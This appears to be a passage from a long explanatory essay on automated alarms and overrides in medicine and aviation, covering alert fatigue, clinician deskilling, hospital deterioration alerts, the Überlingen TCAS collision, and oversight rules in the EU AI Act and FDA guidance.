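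The trial also shows that an override can fail people who need it. Clinicians could get past the block, and the pilots fighting MCAS could cut its power, but for some of them the override was too slow or too obscure. After the trial, the hospitals relied on the arrangement the other group had used during it. When a clinician orders both drugs, a pharmacist calls and can ask why the patient needs them and settle the matter in one conversation.

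### Alerts that people stop reading

The earlier prescribing example assumed that too many alerts could cut the share that doctors heed from 20% to 5%. Ancker and colleagues measured a similar effect in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using records from 112 primary care clinicians in the United States. With each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. If that rate is constant, going from one reminder to five would reduce acceptance from 20% to just under 5%, which is below the example's break-even point.

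Visits with many reminders tend to involve sicker patients and less spare time, so the number of reminders may not explain the whole drop. But Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload. Getting many reminders at once, especially repeats about the same patient, seemed to wear clinicians down. They did not gradually stop responding to a new reminder as the months passed.

The kidney trials fit this fairly well. In the 2021 trial, the software generated 226,316 alerts for 6,030 patients, or about 38 each, including those it kept hidden. But the alert's effect on patients didn't change over the trial, and Wilson and colleagues found no sign that other alerts explained the deaths. In the 2023 trial, the number of these alerts a clinician had already seen did not detectably affect how well the next one worked. This is some evidence against a gradual decline in effectiveness, though the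 alerts had little effect to lose.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes an earlier study by Bedoya and colleagues of software used in other hospitals, which calculated a standard early-warning score and alerted the ward. Clinicians were frustrated by the number of alerts, nurses largely ignored the score, and deaths in hospital didn't fall.

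If repeated alerts do most of the damage, removing them is a simple first remedy. The kidney alert stopped for 48 hours for any clinician who agreed or disagreed with it, but seven clinicians typically opened each patient's record, and each got their own alert. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, goes further with its alarm for patients who are getting worse. According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), the software holds the alarm back if the patient is already getting intensive or comfort care, or if there has been an emergency call or a sepsis alert in the past six hours. The drawback is that a patient who recovers and then gets worse again four hours later won't set off a new alarm.

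### Reliance and loss of skill

Automation bias can do harm from the first day, as it did in the experiments with medical students and with clinicians treating respiratory failure. Loss of skill builds up over time, even if the system is always right, and shows when people have to work without it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using such a tool at the end of 2021. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients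 in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This is a large effect for three months' exposure, perhaps suspiciously large. *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, in The ASCO Post, reports that the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the AI switched on. That is lower than their rate without AI a few months before, although many trials have found that AI increases detection. Either the doctors lost more skill in three months than the AI could make up for, or something else changed.

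Several things other than AI could have caused the drop in adenoma detection. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warns against blaming AI alone. The number of colonoscopies in the study also rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and doctors find fewer adenomas when they hurry.

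A much larger American study points the other way, at least for work with the AI on. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals, comparing 42 hospitals that had received an AI tool with 97 that had not. In routine use, the tool raised detection among doctors of every skill level. That would be hard to explain if doctors generally lost as much skill as the Polish figures suggest.

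That leaves open what the American doctors would find without the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Practice with AI might also teach people what to look for. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than those who had trained without it, but it compared only six doctors. Prospective studies suit the question better than either of these. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed to look for both learning and loss of skill in doctors with different amounts of experience.

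Colonoscopy AI also leads doctors to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. Removing these growths may create extra laboratory work and worry the patient without preventing any cancer.

### The cost of staying silent

These harms are reasons to intervene less, but patients also die because nobody raised an alarm. On general hospital wards, patients often get worse for long periods before anyone notices, as *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* explains. In most of these cases, the decline could have been detected from changes in pulse, breathing or other vital signs. Many hospitals have a rapid response team with critical-care training, but it comes to the bedside only if ward staff notice the problem and call.

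A good alarm can prevent many hospital deaths. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial in 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, in which researchers randomly assigned some units to use a machine-learning warning system based on nurses' records. In those units 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. If the result held at another hospital, rejecting such a system there for fear of alert fatigue would lead to avoidable deaths.

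Less rigorous evidence from London is also favourable. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports that after hospitals there introduced an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), deaths among flagged patients were 14% lower and patients were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour.

Missed interventions are easy to undercount. Staff can complain about needless pop-ups, but when a patient dies after hours of unnoticed decline, the death may seem unavoidable. A hospital that adjusts its alerts according to complaints will therefore tend to end up with too few.

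### Sending the alarm to a second team

A hospital can ease the tradeoff between too many alarms and too few by sending them to a response team instead of to nurses who are looking after several patients. A nurse has to interrupt other work to deal with an alarm. Responding to alarms is the team's job, so it will probably act on more of them, and a needless one interrupts less. In the threshold formula, this raises $B$ and lowers $C$, so the same detector becomes worth using at a lower probability.

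The hospital group RWJBarnabas took this approach with the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that comes with its medical records software. The software updates the score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and the patient's age. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a committee first watched how often the alarm went off and for whom, then made it less sensitive. Patients scoring below 31 are green, 31 to 59 yellow, and 60 or above red. When a score is red, the rapid response team gets a text message with the main reason for the alarm. The committee chose to alert the team rather than the bedside nurse or the patient's own doctor to limit extra work and avoid delay.

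Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarises a study of an AI alarm covering 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Response teams came to 37.5% of these patients after the alarm was in place, up from 25.3% before. Deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and transfers to intensive care didn't rise significantly.

A before-and-after comparison of patients can't prove that the alarms caused the fall in deaths, although Pennic writes that the study proved this. There are also several specific reasons to doubt it here.

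Some of the fall in deaths came from differences between the patients. The raw figures amount to a 24% reduction in the odds of death, but the reduction was 18% after adjustment for the patients' risk. An 18% reduction in the odds would lower the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%.

RWJBarnabas was also trying to reduce deaths in many other ways. *RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%* (Cheney, 2024) lists a sepsis alert, standard orders for treating sepsis, reviews of patients' deaths, better care for patients on ventilators, and work on staffing and beds in intensive care. The group said that by June 2024, deaths across its hospitals had fallen by 20% in two years. But only four of its 12 hospitals had tried the deterioration alarm before it went live in all of them that March, so deaths were evidently falling for other reasons before most of the hospitals had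 the alarm.

The extra visits probably can't explain the result either. Teams visited an additional 12.2% of patients, and mortality was about 3.3 percentage points lower even after adjustment. For the extra visits alone to explain that difference, more than one in four would have had to save a life. Some of the benefit could have come from teams reaching patients sooner whom they would have visited anyway, but the effect still seems very large for a text message.

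Another problem is that the score determines who counts as high-risk. The group was finishing its switch to new records software at about the same time, and if nurses began entering vital signs more often, more patients with brief, mild problems could have reached a score of 60. Suppose 1,000 patients reach it and 231 die. If better records add 200 milder cases, of whom 10 die, the death rate drops from 23.1% to 20.1% even though no lives were saved. Risk adjustment corrects for this only to the extent that it captures how ill the patients were.

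Before-and-after comparisons can be misleading, as the kidney alerts show. *Does acute kidney injury alerting improve patient outcomes?* compared patients at one institution before and after it introduced an alert and found significantly fewer deaths in hospital afterward. None of the three randomized trials of kidney alerts described above found a significant reduction in deaths.

The RWJBarnabas researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the messages to response teams, which is a reasonable reading of the data. A hospital that copied only the messages therefore shouldn't expect the same result.

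### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, sends alarms to remote nurses instead of ward staff. Every hour, its software estimates each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care in the next 12 hours. If the risk is 8% or more, the alarm goes to the specially trained remote nurses, who read the patient's record and call a rapid response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assesses the patient and contacts the doctor. Ward staff never see the score, because Escobar and the other designers wanted to spare them from alert fatigue.

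The 8% threshold implies that a needed alarm does at least 11.5 times as much good as a needless one does harm. That ratio would be hard to defend for a pop-up on every nurse's screen, but is easier to defend when a needless alarm takes up a few minutes of one remote nurse's time. The software also produces only about one new alarm a day for every 35 patients, so a hospital with 350 patients would have about 10 a day.

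Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar could therefore compare patients who set off an alarm with similar patients at hospitals that didn't have the programme yet and with earlier patients, and adjust for the general trend in deaths.

| | RWJBarnabas | Kaiser Permanente |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the alarm | Rapid response team | Remote nurses, who call a rapid response nurse |
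| Comparison | Before and after | Hospitals with the programme and those still waiting for it |
| Deaths without the programme | 23.1%, in hospital | 20.4%, within 30 days of the alarm |
| Deaths with it | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| After adjustment | 18% lower odds | 16% lower risk |

The adjusted relative risk at Kaiser was 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.90. Patients under the programme were also less likely to go to intensive care. Escobar checked whether the attention harmed patients who hadn't set off an alarm and found that they did no worse.

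This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but the alarm was again only one of several changes. Each hospital had response nurses on duty around the clock with no regular patients of their own. Staff got training, and doctors could call for urgent palliative care, which focuses on comfort and what the patient wants. Kaiser also kept improving its computers, record-keeping and working methods during the rollout. Except for the first three, hospitals joined in the order that was most convenient.

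Escobar looked for changes in care that could explain the lower death rate but found none. Measurements of vital signs and treatments were much the same with and without the programme, so Escobar can't rule out that a broad change in the hospitals' culture was the cause. If it was, hiring the nurses and training the staff might have worked nearly as well with a much simpler alarm.

The fairest test of the alarm by itself is a randomized trial by Kollef and colleagues, which Escobar calls more rigorous. Hospital software sent real-time alarms to a rapid response team for some patients and not for others. Patients whose alarms were sent went home sooner, but they were no less likely to die or need intensive care. The trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study and could have missed a moderate benefit. Together, the two studies suggest that a second team is a promising way to use an alarm,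 and that the staff who answer it may matter more than the software.

A second team costs money, and Kaiser spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, which a small hospital can't do. A second team also doesn't stop the software from missing patients. At Kaiser's threshold, it catches only 49% of those who go on to deteriorate, so the ward staff have to keep watching as carefully as they would without the remote nurses. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these patients, and the remote nurses could handle some of the extra false alarms without adding to the ward's work.

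## Who has the last word

When Kaiser Permanente's software raises an alarm, a doctor still decides on treatment. The doctor has *formal authority*, the right to make the final decision. The software's *actual influence* is how much it changes that decision, which is best measured in cases where the doctor and the software disagree. If doctors followed the software in 95 of every 100 disagreements, it would in effect determine treatment, even if it were labeled advisory.

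An advisory system can gain that much influence when the person has no time to check the advice or finds it easier to accept than to refuse. The same can happen when an employer orders staff to follow the advice, or punishes only those who ignored it and turned out to be wrong. Herrmann describes cases in which an AI component makes decisions and people carry them out without question, taking part in the process but exercising no judgment.

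A system that acts by itself can still leave the person some control. Auto GCAS flies the aircraft, but a pilot who is awake can cancel the manoeuvre. Herrmann gives the example of a car that parks itself. A driver who sees small children coming can pause it until they have passed, or take over the steering to keep it off the soil around a tree, and the car then goes back to parking. People are more likely to use an override like this than an emergency stop, because they lose so little by using it.

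### An advisory that pilots must obey

The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners has little direct control over the aircraft but strongly influences what pilots do. It tracks nearby aircraft, and if it calculates that one is on a collision course, it first issues a *traffic advisory*, which alerts the pilots and gives them time to prepare. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

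On most aircraft, TCAS can't carry out its own advice. According to RASG-PA's *Use of TCAS*, a safety advisory for the Americas, only Airbus aircraft with a special autopilot function respond automatically. On other aircraft, pilots must disconnect the autopilot and start the climb or descent by hand within five seconds. TCAS would rank fairly low on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it only suggests an action. Yet international rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite.

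### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the final report by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

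| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 134 | The Tupolev's crew notice the Boeing on their TCAS display, 27 nautical miles away |
| 128 | An alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, who tries to phone Zurich but can't get through |
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both cockpits |
| 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | As he finishes, TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
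| 29 | The controller, unaware of either advisory, repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing's pilots report their descent by radio, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's pilots received an instruction only from TCAS, and they followed it. The Tupolev's pilots received contradictory instructions from TCAS and the controller. A copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

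The Tupolev crew's choice was understandable. The controller had radar, gave his instruction before the TCAS advisory, and repeated it. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. But the Boeing's crew were following TCAS and descending too. The BFU concluded that the Tupolev's crew had not considered that an advisory to climb very probably meant the other aircraft had one to descend.

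The pilots' manual didn't make clear whether to follow the controller or a TCAS resolution advisory. It described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and advisories as recommendations, but it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory. The airline had no simulator with TCAS, and neither pilot had responded to a real advisory before.

### How the rule changed

Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, two airliners nearly collided over Japan, injuring passengers and crew. ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets standards for international flying, notes in *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) that in both cases a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS and pilots manoeuvred against the TCAS advisory.

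Two months after Überlingen, ICAO (2002) reminded governments that under its 1997 training objectives, pilots were already supposed to follow the advisory in such a conflict. But those objectives were in an attachment to a letter, and the operating procedures were much vaguer.

ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Aircraft Operations* (2003) removed most of the doubt about whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. Pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or ground proximity take precedence over TCAS.

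The same document preserves the captain's "full authority" to choose the best way to avoid a collision, so the rule greatly increased the influence of TCAS without formally taking the decision away from the pilot. BFU accepted in principle that pilots should have the final decision, but observed that they have no better basis for making it than TCAS has.

Two later incidents show what can happen when crews follow the rule and when they don't. EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes a Boeing 737 whose crew received an advisory to descend after the controller had told them to climb. They descended, the crew of the other aircraft followed their own advisory to climb, and the two aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. Learmount reported in FlightGlobal that the crew of a Boeing 767 obeyed a controller's order to climb despite an advisory to descend. The other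 aircraft had an advisory to climb, and the two missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. The second incident shows that a written rule doesn't guarantee obedience, but two incidents with different flight paths can't establish how much safer obedience is.

### When should a system overrule a professional?

The argument for letting a system overrule a professional, whether by taking control or through a rule of obedience, has four premises:

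1. The system is more often right than the person in this class of case.
2. The person will not correct the error in time.
3. The harm is grave.
4. Nobody needs an override for cases the system can't see.

A system can be more accurate overall and still be a poor choice to overrule people, because overruling matters only when the two disagree. If software answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, a doctor 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 14% of cases, and the doctor will be right in about a third of those. But if the doctor disagrees mainly when the patient has said something that isn't in the record, the doctor could be right in most of the disagreements. Many of the Georgia State advisers seem to have disagreed with their software mainly when a student had told them something that wasn't in the record.

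One way to decide whether the person or the system should have the last word is to count how often each is right when they disagree. No such count settles the question for TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, but pilots are clearly at a disadvantage. Before the Überlingen collision, the two aircraft were approaching each other at more than 700 knots in the dark, and neither crew could judge the other's height or path by eye. The controller was also unreliable, telling the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right when it was ahead to the left.

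Unlike most other systems, TCAS also works best when everyone follows its advice. The Boeing crew responded correctly, but their response was fatal because the Tupolev's pilots disobeyed. A doctor who ignores an allergy alert doesn't make other doctors' alerts any less useful. Doctors would therefore have less reason to obey medical software even if it were as accurate as TCAS.

One objection to the premise that people can't correct the error in time is that somebody else wasted the time. At Überlingen, a working telephone line would have given Zurich up to two minutes' warning, and a second controller might have noticed the conflict earlier still. Automation shouldn't be an excuse for bad staffing, but a last line of defence is for when everything else has failed, and only 36 seconds remained when the advisories came. The objection is stronger in a hospital, where a pharmacist can often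 call the doctor before the patient takes the first dose. As long as there is time for that call, the system doesn't need to overrule anyone.

Grave harm is a reason for caution as well as for action, since a mistaken intervention can also kill people, as MCAS did. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $B$ to $C$, so high stakes favor intervention only when the harm prevented is much worse than the harm of wrongly overruling someone. For TCAS it usually is. An unnecessary climb takes an aircraft briefly off its cleared path, and ICAO requires pilots to change that path no more than the advisory demands, while a collision can kill everyone on board. The difference is less dependable when a system blocks a prescription, since blocks have left patients waiting days for warfarin or an antibiotic.

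The hardest premise to establish is that nobody needs an override for cases the system can't detect. Designers can't list everything they have left out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* recounts the best-known example. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the report, partly because a real attack was unlikely to involve so few missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

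Petrov's case is a strong argument for keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons, where a mistaken launch would be as terrible as anything it was meant to prevent. It is a weaker argument for human control of other systems because, as the magazine points out, it is a single case, and nobody hears about it when warning systems work well. An override also helps only if the person can detect something the system misses.

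TCAS can reverse its advisory to one crew when the other crew does the opposite of its own advisory, but only under certain conditions, including a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending together and never met the conditions, so TCAS kept advising the Boeing's pilots to descend. They were free to disobey, but at night they had no way of knowing that they should.

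ICAO handles unseen cases with a narrow override. A pilot can refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft but can't do the opposite of what it instructs, and the procedures name the warnings that take priority over it. A hospital could similarly let a doctor lift a severe-allergy block at once for stated reasons, such as a recent test that ruled out the allergy. Most of Penda's red alerts would not qualify for a block, since clinicians there usually have time to think.

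### For their own good or for someone else's

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that preventing harm to others can justify forcing someone to do something, but that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. He allowed an exception for someone about to cross a bridge they don't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river.

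Auto GCAS fits Mill's exception almost perfectly when the pilot is alone and unconscious. Overruling an alert adult who understands and accepts a risk is much harder to defend. If a system protects only its user, the user should normally be able to adjust it or turn it off.

A doctor's freedom to prescribe exists for the patient's benefit. The doctor has no personal right to make a dangerous mistake with someone else's body, and the Tupolev's 60 passengers had not agreed to let the crew choose whether to follow TCAS or the controller. When other people bear the harm, they need a say alongside the professional in how often the system intervenes, usually through a hospital or regulator that acts for them.

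A block meant to protect patients can also overrule them. Suppose a dying patient asks for enough morphine to control severe pain, knowing it may shorten their life. A block on high doses would override the patient's choice as well as the doctor's. The doctor therefore needs a quick way to record the patient's choice and lift the block on that basis, though the doctor's confidence alone would not be enough reason to lift it.

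### Answerable without control

People often hold the last human in a process responsible for its result. That is fair only if the person could have known something was wrong, had the time and means to change it, and could have done so without an unreasonable penalty. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

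The controller at Überlingen was partly in that position. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years, so he was working at two screens and handling a delayed aircraft on another frequency. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning, but nothing on his screen showed that the warning was off. He also didn't know that other qualified staff in the room could have helped him. After TCAS intervened, he kept directing an aircraft without knowing that its crew had another instruction.

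The controller still made a mistake. The two aircraft had been at the same height for about five minutes before he acted, and the BFU listed his late instruction among the immediate causes. But it also blamed his employer, Skyguide, for allowing one person to do the work of several. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. In 2004 a man who had lost his family in the crash killed the controller, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide.

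European aviation law now moves responsibility along with control. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, Britain's copy of the European rule, once an aircraft leaves its assigned path to follow an advisory from its collision-avoidance system, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. After the pilot reports the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller becomes responsible again on acknowledging that the aircraft is back under normal instructions.

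That leaves a dangerous interval before the pilot reports anything. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report, partly because the radio channel was busy. The BFU recommended that aircraft send advisories to controllers automatically. Controllers would then know that they had lost control, and they would be relieved of the blame.

Hospitals can create the same problem by requiring a doctor's signature. Suppose a hospital gives a doctor 200 AI-written prescriptions to approve in an hour, which allows 18 seconds for each. The doctor is fairly responsible for a mistake that is obvious in 18 seconds, but the managers who set the pace should be responsible for one that takes five minutes to find. The doctor can still explain how the harder mistake got through without taking the blame.

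How a hospital assigns blame also affects who decides in practice. If it investigates doctors who override the software but excuses those who follow bad advice, cautious doctors will follow all of the software's advice. The software will then have the last word, even though its formal authority hasn't changed. A hospital that wants independent judgment has to review cases where doctors wrongly followed the software as carefully as cases where they wrongly overrode it.

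### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with human authority in Article 14, which covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. As the text in European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, their design must allow people to oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", to:

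- understand the system's abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Two qualified people must normally confirm an identification made by certain remote biometric systems, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it.

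None of this applies yet. The EU postponed it in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, which National Law Review describes as the first substantive amendment to the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses named in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The Annex III uses, which include employment, credit and policing, had an original date of August 2026. Annex I products include medical devices. Cars and civil aircraft come under separate EU safety laws, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

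Article 14 gives people the ability to override a system, but not necessarily permission to do so. The Tupolev's pilots could have ignored TCAS under any rule, because only they could move the controls. A hospital could buy software with a working override and then order its staff never to use it. Article 26 of the Act offers some protection, because it requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A doctor ordered to accept every recommendation arguably lacks that authority.

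People do catch some errors, as Petrov did. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore overgeneralizes when it objects that the law relies on human oversight without evidence that it works. But the respiratory-failure experiment suggests that knowing about a bias is not enough to prevent it. A company that wants to show its oversight is effective should therefore measure how often its overseers catch wrong outputs.

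### What the FDA treats as advice

US law approaches the issue by asking which medical software is a regulated device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision support for health professionals. The US Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance is not binding. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

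1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional or offers recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

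Software fails the third criterion if its output is directive, such as a single specific diagnosis or treatment. A list of treatments can qualify, even with the best one at the top. When only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements against software that gives just that option, as long as the software meets the other criteria.

Time-critical software fails the fourth criterion, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The FDA also argues that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, citing one conference paper from 2004. The agency's Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, illustrate the distinction with pairs of similar programs:

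| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

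An alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device, even if it uses only the patient's record. The FDA considers whether a doctor has a realistic chance to assess the alarm before acting, even if the doctor is free to ignore it. This test comes closer to measuring the alarm's actual influence than a rule about who signs the order would. An alarm for deteriorating patients, like those at RWJBarnabas and Kaiser, would probably be a device for the same reason.

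The FDA lists notices about drug allergies among its examples of software that can be exempt, so the amoxicillin alert could qualify. Software that replaced the amoxicillin with another drug probably couldn't, because it would no longer be supporting the doctor's judgment. If software counts as a device, its maker can still sell it but may first need the FDA's clearance or approval.

Time pressure counted against exemption in the 2022 guidance too. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA moved the issue from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and that it still hasn't defined "time-critical". Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) also describes much of the new guidance as a reframing of the old. Both are law firms whose readers include software companies,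 which need to know where the line falls. A prediction for the next 24 hours is on one side and a 90-day prediction is on the other, but the cutoff between them is unclear.

The exemption can also encourage less safe designs. A company that wants to avoid device regulation has a reason to offer a list of possibilities for a doctor to consider at leisure, even when one clear alarm would be safer for the patient. The FDA's leniency towards single recommendations reduces that incentive in routine care but doesn't extend to emergencies, where a clear instruction may help most.

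## Testing an intervention policy

Much in the FDA's guidance depends on whether a doctor will have time to check an alarm, but only a test can show what doctors do when one goes off. Few such tests have been published. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes a study that searched a trial registry and the medical literature for 1,357 AI devices the agency had authorized. The study found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for three of them, though companies may have run others without publishing them.

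### Why accuracy is not enough

An alarm helps a patient only if it goes off, someone acts on it and the action works. Suppose 100 patients on a ward are going to deteriorate. The software flags 80 of them, staff act on half of those alarms, and acting early saves one patient in four, so 10 people are saved. Software that flagged 90 would save about 11. Persuading staff to act on three-quarters of the original 80 alarms would save 15.

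In *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stroeve (2023) simulated encounters between aircraft using either TCAS II, the current standard, or the newer ACAS Xa. Whether pilots responded to advisories affected risk far more than which system they used. Yet most validation studies have given limited attention to differences among pilots, as Stroeve notes in another paper.

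People's responses also change with use, and a test that lasts an afternoon can't detect this. Someone seeing an alert for the hundredth time may trust it more than at first, or may have stopped reading it.

Developers usually start with the tests that are cheapest and put nobody at risk. *AI as an intervention*, which argues for judging medical AI by patient outcomes, recommends using past records and silent trials to choose a system before paying for a randomized trial.

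### Simulating crashes and replaying ordinary flights

*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025), funded by the FAA, is a good example of early testing. It evaluated NASA's ground-avoidance software for light aircraft, configured for a Cessna 172.

Simulated flights tested whether the software prevents crashes. Each flight started with a Cessna at a random point over 2,500 square miles of southern California, with a random speed, bank angle and wind. One autopilot flew the aircraft towards the ground. Once a second, the software compared the aircraft's possible escape paths with a terrain map. If the software triggered an escape, a second autopilot flew it, climbing straight ahead or in a turn to either side.

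The software acted in 49,804 of 64,493 runs. The aircraft still hit the ground in 771 of the runs in which the software acted, so the protection rate was 98.45%. The crashes were concentrated in the mountains, and many happened at low speed. Escapes to the left worked slightly less often than escapes to the right (96.6% compared with 98.8%), probably because the software predicted left turns less accurately. Engineers can fix a fault like that before anyone flies with the system.

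This test couldn't show whether the software acts too often. The autopilot was always trying to reach the ground, so software that pulled up far too readily would still have done very well. To check for this, Hook and colleagues ran the software on recordings of 8,241 real flight segments by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles, none of which had ended in a collision. The software would have acted at least once in 34% of the segments, and 6,757 times in 3,377 hours of flying, or about twice an hour.

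Replay alone would have been just as misleading, because software that never acted would have got a perfect score. Suppose one flight in 100,000 would otherwise hit the ground. Taken together, the two results imply that the software would very probably save that flight but would also interrupt about 34,000 others.

The recordings showed that most activations happened near runways, often when pilots were practising landing and taking off again without stopping. The software already ignored terrain inside a rectangle around each known runway. In one month's flights, this cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819, but many of the rest occurred just outside the rectangle. In most simulations, the aircraft cleared the ground by more than the 50 feet the software aims for, so the software could probably also reduce activations by waiting longer, with only a little less protection.

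### What replay cannot show

Hook and colleagues generally counted an activation as needless because the flight ended safely, but a safe ending doesn't prove there was no danger. They judged several activations to be justified during a training flight in which the pilot practised emergency landings. A few others came from faulty recordings in which the altitude suddenly dropped almost to zero. The recordings also left out the bank angle, which the researchers had to estimate, and the wind, which they ignored.

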